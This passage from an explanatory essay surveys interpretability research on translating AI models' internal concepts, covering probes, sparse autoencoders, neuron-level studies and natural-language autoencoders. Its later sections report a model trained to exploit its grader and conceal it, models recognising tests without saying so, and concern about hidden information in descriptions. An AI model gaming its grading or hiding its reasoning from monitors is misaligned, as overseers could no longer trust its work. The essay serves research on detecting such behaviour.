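where the ceiling is how well the large model does after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 70, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would recover none of it.

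With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level model as the teacher, simple training recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Simple training recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. Of the three kinds of task tested, which also included chess puzzles, this one is the closest to learning human values.

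EleutherAI later found weak-to-strong generalization consistently across 21 language datasets, with a small Qwen model and the larger Llama 3 8B. Most attempts to improve it failed, and only a version of the confidence term may have helped. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that a weak model can bring out latent knowledge in a strong one, and that refining the weak model's labels can overcome basic limits of simply fine-tuning on them. The proof treats the task as transferring a prior over latent concepts from one model to the other, so it seems to assume that both models can represent those concepts.

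Burns and colleagues suggested that the student improves on its teacher because it already has the right abilities from its earlier training, and the labels only indicate which ability to use. They also said their results might be too optimistic, because human errors may be easier for a superhuman AI to imitate than GPT-2's errors are for GPT-4, and because GPT-4's training text already contained plenty of human work on the tasks it was tested on.

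### Learning from a toy model

Demski connects this research to the older problem in *Weak to strong generalization* (2025), an essay that the Alignment Forum lists under "Ontological Crisis". He compares the student to someone learning from a textbook full of typos. If the reader considers only grammatical sentences, they can't learn the typos, so they learn a roughly corrected version of the book. A much more capable reader could learn to predict the typos too. Demski therefore expects the effect to disappear at some point as the gap between student and teacher grows.

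The result also depends on the student's earlier training data. If the student works by finding the closest match to its teacher's labels in that data, the closest match needs to be the writing of a competent, honest person. If GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of text by the fine-tuned GPT-2, it could have matched the labels by imitating GPT-2. If the desired behaviour is beyond anything people have written, there may be no match.

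Demski asks more generally how an agent should learn from a "toy model", one that captures something but that the agent can't trust in detail. The human world model might be a toy model to an AI with a better one. Training on endless examples from a toy model treats them as observations of the world, so a strong enough learner will reproduce the toy model, including its errors.

His remedy is to let each example shift the learner's odds without settling the matter, and to limit the total shift to what the toy model is worth as evidence. Suppose the learner starts by giving a claim odds of 1 to 9, or 10 per cent. If every supporting example doubled the odds, ten of them would raise the probability above 99 per cent. But if the first doubles the odds, the second multiplies them by the square root of 2, the third by the fourth root of 2, and so on, the odds can never exceed 4 to 9, or about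 31 per cent.

Demski's proposal resembles external reference semantics, since it treats a crude description as evidence about something else. Like de Blanc's rule, it also requires the two models to share data. De Blanc's models shared sensor readings, and Demski's share tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The learner can therefore compare predictions, but it still needs a way to translate anything the toy model refers to beyond the text. Demski admits that he finished the formal details in a hurry and that the idea offers no additional hope of superhuman performance.

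### Black and white, or mine and yours

One of the clearest tests of a real difference in representation used Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from random games, using only move names such as "E3" and no boards or rules. The network learned to predict legal moves.

Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the position of each disc. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. A nonlinear probe was wrong less than 2 per cent of the time, so the network held the information but seemed not to encode it linearly. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network did encode it linearly, but represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were wrong only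 about 1 per cent of the time.

Describing discs as black or white gives the same information as describing them as "mine" or "yours" to anyone who knows whose turn it is. But a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no single set of weights can identify black discs throughout a game. This is a small example of Yudkowsky's "unknown representation". The researchers knew exactly what a black disc was but still looked for the wrong representation of it. They could guess the network's own categories because people can also think in terms of "mine" and "yours", and after that the translation took one line.

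DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In 2022 researchers reported that linear probes could find many human chess concepts in it. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues looked instead for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that accounted for its own games better than human ones. They showed four grandmasters chess positions that illustrated these patterns, and all four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind.

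AlphaZero is better evidence about ontologies than any language model, because it could not have picked up human concepts from human text. It still developed many human chess concepts, as Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis would predict, along with others that experts had to learn from examples. But AlphaZero and human players were describing the same 64 squares and the same rules, whereas MIRI's hypothetical diamond-making AI might not even have agreed with its designers about what the world is made of.

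### Do separate networks end up alike?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", that different networks, as they improve, converge on the same representation of the world behind their data. They gave about 1,000 images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten other pairs with the most similar activations in each model, then counted how many pairs were on both lists. Better language models had more pairs in common with a strong vision model.

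The highest score was about 0.16, so the lists typically shared one or two items out of ten. Two random lists from a set that size would share about 1 per cent of their items, so the overlap is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a genuine difference.

Later tests narrowed the claim. In 2026 Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures tend to give larger networks higher scores even by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of activations disappeared, but the overlap in which items were close neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reported the same year that this overlap shrinks substantially when networks are compared on millions of items instead of a thousand. At that scale, two models may both place a picture among dogs but differ in which other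 dogs they place closest to it.

In 2025 Jha and colleagues obtained a stronger result using only text models. They translated between different models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that each model uses to represent a whole passage, without any matched pairs to learn from. Their method requires an embedding to remain nearly unchanged after being translated into the other model's format and back, much as de Blanc's maps $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ had to. The similarity between translated and true embeddings reached 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match.

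A method similar to de Blanc's therefore works on models far larger than his corridor example. But these models all learned from human writing, so agreement between them is weak evidence about an AI that learned from something else. Having similar neighbours is also a weaker condition than the one in Wentworth and Lorell's theorems, which require one latent variable to determine another.

### Sparse autoencoders

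Probes find only what somebody thinks to look for. Researchers therefore wanted a complete list of a network's concepts, and for several years their main tool was the sparse autoencoder. It is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation $x$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and training pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero, so only a few directions, called features, are active at a time. A person or another AI then looks at the texts that most strongly activate a feature and tries to name the feature. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one of its Claude models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

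The method assumes superposition, meaning that networks store more concepts than they have neurons (the individual units in a layer) by spreading each concept over many neurons. If the dictionary matched the network's real concepts, designers could look up "diamond" and attach a goal to it, which would be a large step towards ontology identification.

The dictionaries leave a lot out, though. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes a model's predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting it on a linear scale, although the same change is much more serious for a model that already predicts well. Nanda replied that converting errors into computing power is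 difficult and that an imperfect autoencoder might still be a useful tool.

EleutherAI said full success would mean describing every feature, having a language model predict from the descriptions when each would be active, and putting the predictions back into the network without changing its behavior. This would rewrite the network in readable terms. The autoencoders' own errors were enough to prevent this. Other researchers trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores often can't show whether an autoencoder has captured anything the network learned.

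*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. A poor reconstruction could mean that a network uses concepts nobody would recognise, or that a sum of fixed directions is the wrong way to describe familiar ones.

### Back to single neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued for the second explanation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped present the original evidence for superposition, which was that an image model appeared to store its concept of a car among unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks he misread that evidence, because nothing later in the network used that combination of neurons to detect cars.

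He estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas have branched out from one idea to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included.

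That caution matters here because a person, or an AI trained on human text, judges what counts as "one job". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested such judgements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron in a Qwen model, and a judge that saw only the description distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In the same study, switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Bushnaq's warning about small changes in error applies to this figure too.

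In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, Inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many. Even if each neuron were easy to describe, the explanation of a single prediction might still be too long for anyone to follow.

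*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), work done for an Anthropic programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

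They interpreted the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy data and more reliably identifies the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens outputs tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a concept people have no word for would show up as the nearest tokens or as nonsense, and might be easy to overlook.

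These results are evidence against the "messy" mismatch that ARC feared in 2021, at least in today's language models. They are less useful for finding a particular concept. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches.

### Turning activity into text

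In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool that describes a language model's activations in sentences, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the model together. The first receives an activation $h$ from the original model and writes a description $z$. The second receives only $z$ and produces a reconstruction $\hat{h}$ of the activation. Training reduces the average of $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, so the first copy earns more reward for descriptions that let the second reconstruct $h$ more accurately.

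This resembles the most popular prize-winning approach in ARC's contest. ARC objected that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. The team credits this to first training both copies on summaries of the text. Without that stage, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

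The finished tools account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description, using "mouse" in place of "rabbit". They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time, so the description had evidently captured something that influenced what the model wrote.

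Descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, attributes to Anthropic the finding that most of the claims in these descriptions are implausible. The original paper is milder, reporting a substantial rate of false claims but finding that most claims are at least related to the text and that general themes are more reliable than details. People can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about what the model was considering this way, and ARC's breaker had identified such questions as ones a reporter could get wrong.

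Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used indirect checks. They expected a model to treat an artificial test as a test more often than it treated an ordinary conversation as one. The descriptions mentioned testing in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, but in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested in its written output. When the researchers made the test questions more realistic, the descriptions tended to mention testing less often.

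They also gave AI investigators a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its grading system and to hide that it was doing so. Investigators with the new tool could discover the underlying cause of its behavior without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The autoencoders had a feature for one symptom, putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting the grader. One caution is that the describing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the relevant documents as well as the activation.

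In all these cases, the tool translated a model's activity into English, and the model had been trained largely on human writing. It is unknown whether the missing 20 to 40 per cent of the variance contains concepts without a name, noise, or detail that doesn't fit in a few hundred words. The method would have trouble telling these apart, because training rewards the nearest English description even when no good one exists. Demski wanted an AI to recognise when it had no good translation, and a low reconstruction score for a particular activation might serve as a rough warning.

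### Concepts beyond human text

On a hopeful reading, these results make the old worry less pressing. People write about what they care about, so a network that predicts their writing well has to represent those things. Neurons with short descriptions, embeddings that can be translated between models, and activity that can be put into English all fit this account. If it is right, ontology identification for such systems means finding a concept the network already has and checking that the label is accurate. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model exploits flaws in its reward, and shows that probes can detect it.

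Others answer that the worry was always about more capable systems. An AI that could predict the world better without human concepts would have no reason to keep them unless its training or goal gave it one. AlphaZero shows on a small scale that a network can go beyond human concepts when it learns from results instead of from people. Language models also increasingly learn from rewards for completing tasks, and those rewards don't depend on whether a person could understand the model's internal steps.

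In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's team had moved from seeking a full account of how networks work to safety research expected to produce results within 18 months. One reason was that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This makes translation more necessary, but it doesn't show that translation has become harder or clearly support the second view, because silent reasoning can still use familiar concepts. Lindsey reports that turning internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on it, although the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

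Current language models do seem to contain human concepts, although nearly every tool describes what it finds in human words. This may not hold for a system that keeps learning. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their original versions and found that the new behaviour reused functions that neurons already had, which suggests that a neuron's label could survive modest retraining. No known experiment has attached a goal to a labelled neuron, trained the network until its concepts changed, and then checked what the goal referred to.
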